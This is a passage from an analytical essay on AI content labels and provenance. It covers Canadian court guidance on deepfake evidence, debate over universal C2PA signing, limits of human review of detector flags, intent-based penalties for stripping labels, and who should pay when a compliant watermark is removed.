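In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published updated guidelines to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidelines aren't binding and create no new law. According to the defence lawyer Kyla Lee (2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*), the council separates three questions: whether an item is what the party presenting it claims, whether a court can rely on it for a given purpose, and how much it matters beside the other evidence. A recording can therefore be authentic and still carry little weight.

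The council also distinguishes a challenge to a file from a challenge to its content. Logs and metadata can help show that a file has not changed since it was saved, but not that the content was real when first recorded. A judge who followed this advice would accept a valid camera signature as evidence that the file was intact, but still ask what had been in front of the lens. The council suggests asking who vouches for the evidence and listening for cautious phrases such as "I received this video from another person".

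The council considers commercial deepfake detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to decide whether something is real. A party who relies on a detector should have an expert explain its method and error rates. Claims that something is fake need evidence too, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a motive to fabricate. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

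Canadian judges can give a doubtful recording less weight without first deciding whether the burden of proof has shifted. This flexibility suits labels, which are rarely worthless or conclusive, but it makes outcomes harder to predict. Ontario may soon adopt more specific rules. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that draft civil rules would cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November.

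### Would signing everything solve the problem?

In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke calls it pointless to sign only AI images, because anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can remove the signature. If every camera signed by default and every platform kept the signatures, an unsigned picture would be rare and suspicious. He estimates that about 600 of the 900,000 images uploaded each year to FotoForensics, a site that analyses pictures, are signed, and that nearly all of those 600 are AI-made. People upload pictures there because they doubt them, so the sample isn't typical, but the share of signed images would have to be hundreds of times higher to change his conclusion.

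The hoax picture of Senator McConnell is a counterexample, because fact-checkers at Snopes used its AI mark to expose it even though most genuine photographs carried no signature. Labeling only AI output is useful against people who don't bother to remove the labels. Goedecke similarly expects technically skilled people to defeat universal signing, but thinks it would still reduce deception because most people lack the skill.

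Nearly universal signing would also be hardest on the few honest people left out. Suppose there are a million genuine photographs and 10,000 fabricated ones. If 99% of the genuine ones and 5% of the fabricated ones are signed, then 10,000 genuine and 9,500 fabricated photographs are unsigned. A missing signature is strong evidence of fabrication, since it multiplies the odds by 95, but anyone who treated every unsigned photograph as fake would be wrong more than half the time.

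The 10,000 would not be a random sample. They would include people with old or cheap phones, people whose messaging app discarded the signature, and people who turned signing off because a government might identify them. Some would have filmed police violence or a war crime, and the person they accuse would have the most to gain from pointing out the missing signature. The insurer's rule on signed photographs had the same effect on honest policyholders.

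Goedecke thinks attribution is good for whistleblowers overall because it helps them answer the accusation that AI made their evidence. Goedecke also thinks those in danger can strip the metadata, but then they can't use it to answer the accusation. A fairer rule is to hold a missing signature against people only if they could easily have provided one. An insurer that gives customers a free app that signs photographs can reasonably ask why a claimant didn't use it. A court has no such reason to doubt a bystander with a seven-year-old phone, and should look for the original file, a second recording from another angle, or a witness.

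### Showing the public only what is certain

Young and colleagues propose that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results, meaning those where a signed manifest's hash matches the file. Investigators would get the weaker signals too. The reason is that a journalist treats a surviving watermark as one clue among several, while someone scrolling through a feed may take it as conclusive.

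The McConnell picture is again an awkward case for the Microsoft rule. Its watermark survived screenshots, but a screenshot is a new file whose hash can't match the original's, so the public would not have seen the result that exposed the hoax. Snopes might still have seen it as an investigator and could have published its findings, so the rule would have delayed the correction, not prevented it. That delay matters more for a councillor targeted by a fake video two days before an election.

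Withholding weak results also leaves most files with no result, which people may take as a sign that something is wrong. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of media without provenance as signing spreads, and suggest that tools may then need to display a notice that an item's origin can't be established. This notice would help people who film abuses without a signing device only if viewers understood it as neutral.

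### Labels that inform but never decide

Many people would accept labels as evidence only if a person always makes the decision. The Canadian council takes this position on detectors, and the arithmetic supports it wherever a wrong decision does serious harm. A person can find out that a student used AI only to translate, or that a flagged photograph has an untouched original.

Human review is difficult at high volume. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 409,500 flags in the example with 5% AI-made texts, the work would take about 68,000 hours, or a year for 38 people. If a platform promised human review without hiring that many people, its reviewers would approve whatever the detector reported, and the outcome would still depend on the label. Review also takes time for the person under suspicion, who may have to pay for a lawyer.

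A more practical rule reserves human review for decisions that are hard to reverse. A platform can add a small notice automatically if the poster can remove it with one appeal, but it should not cut off someone's income because of a flag alone. If a file's hash doesn't match its manifest, no human judgment is needed to conclude that the file is not the one the signer signed, but someone still has to find out whether a forger or a messaging app changed it.

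### Punishing deceit instead of the state of the file

A law could ignore whether a label is present and punish only people who falsify, remove or misuse one to deceive. It would spare a documentary filmmaker who deletes her name from a clip, and an engineer who removes a watermark from a translation of her own report. Unlike rules about files, it would also cover a rival who runs a genuine photograph through an AI editor and then presents the accurate label as proof that the photograph is fake. China already limits its ban on deleting labels to malicious deletion.

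Intent is hard to prove, though, and software can create a false label when nobody meant to deceive. Getty Images, a picture agency, is suing Stability AI, whose image generator produced pictures carrying Getty's watermark. *Stability AI challenges Getty copyright claim over watermark intent standard* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that Stability argued at an April hearing that the watermarks didn't matter because Getty had not plausibly alleged the intent that section 1202(a) of the Copyright Act requires. But a viewer who sees Getty's watermark on an invented scene is misled just as much whether or not anyone intended it.

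Having to prove intent also weakens deterrence. If it reduces the chance of a penalty from 2% to 0.5%, the penalty has to be four times as large to have the same effect on someone indifferent to risk. A reasonable compromise is to require proof of intent in cases against individuals, who handle few files and often don't know what their software does, and to hold companies that process millions of files to fixed duties regardless of intent.

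### Who pays when someone strips a compliant mark

Suppose a fraudster uses a law-abiding company's generator to make a video of a doctor recommending a worthless arthritis cure. The company adds a manifest and a watermark. Somebody removes both, the video spreads on a social network, and 200 patients lose €1,000 each.

If the fraudster removed the marks, the fraudster should repay the whole €200,000, because he or she meant to deceive and could easily have avoided the harm. But the patients may never find the fraudster, or the fraudster may have no money, so they will seek repayment from the platform and the provider.

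The case against the platform is strongest if its own software discarded the manifest. If the file arrived already stripped, the platform had nothing to preserve. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A platform that could preserve manifests for €50,000 a year would therefore be negligent not to if doing so would prevent €60,000 of fraud, but not if it would prevent only €20,000.

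Even a careless platform caused only the losses that a label would have prevented. If 30% of the patients would have noticed the label and kept their money, the platform's share is €60,000. Evidence for such a figure is thin because experiments have produced conflicting results on how much labels change what people do. In courts that require each victim to show that the label would probably have prevented their loss, a 30% chance is not enough, so no patient would recover anything. Public penalties such as California's $5,000 per violation avoid this problem because nobody has to prove individual losses, but they don't repay the patients.

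Making the provider pay for every stripped mark would place liability on a party that is easy to find and can insure itself, and would give it a reason to build stronger marks. But Young and colleagues describe permanent marks as technically unfeasible, because sophisticated attackers can remove even the best ones. The provider would therefore pay for harm that no amount of care could prevent, and could not recover the money from a fraudster nobody can find.

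Removing the mark also destroys the easiest proof of which company made the video. The patients would have to rely on the provider's records, so a provider that kept good records would pay, while one that kept none, or whose open-source model runs on strangers' computers, would escape liability. Strict liability would thus give companies a reason to know less about their own output. A better rule would make the provider pay if its mark was weaker than current methods allow, or if it refused to search its records on the victims' behalf. If it failed to keep records it could reasonably have kept, a court could presume the video came from its system when other evidence pointed that way.
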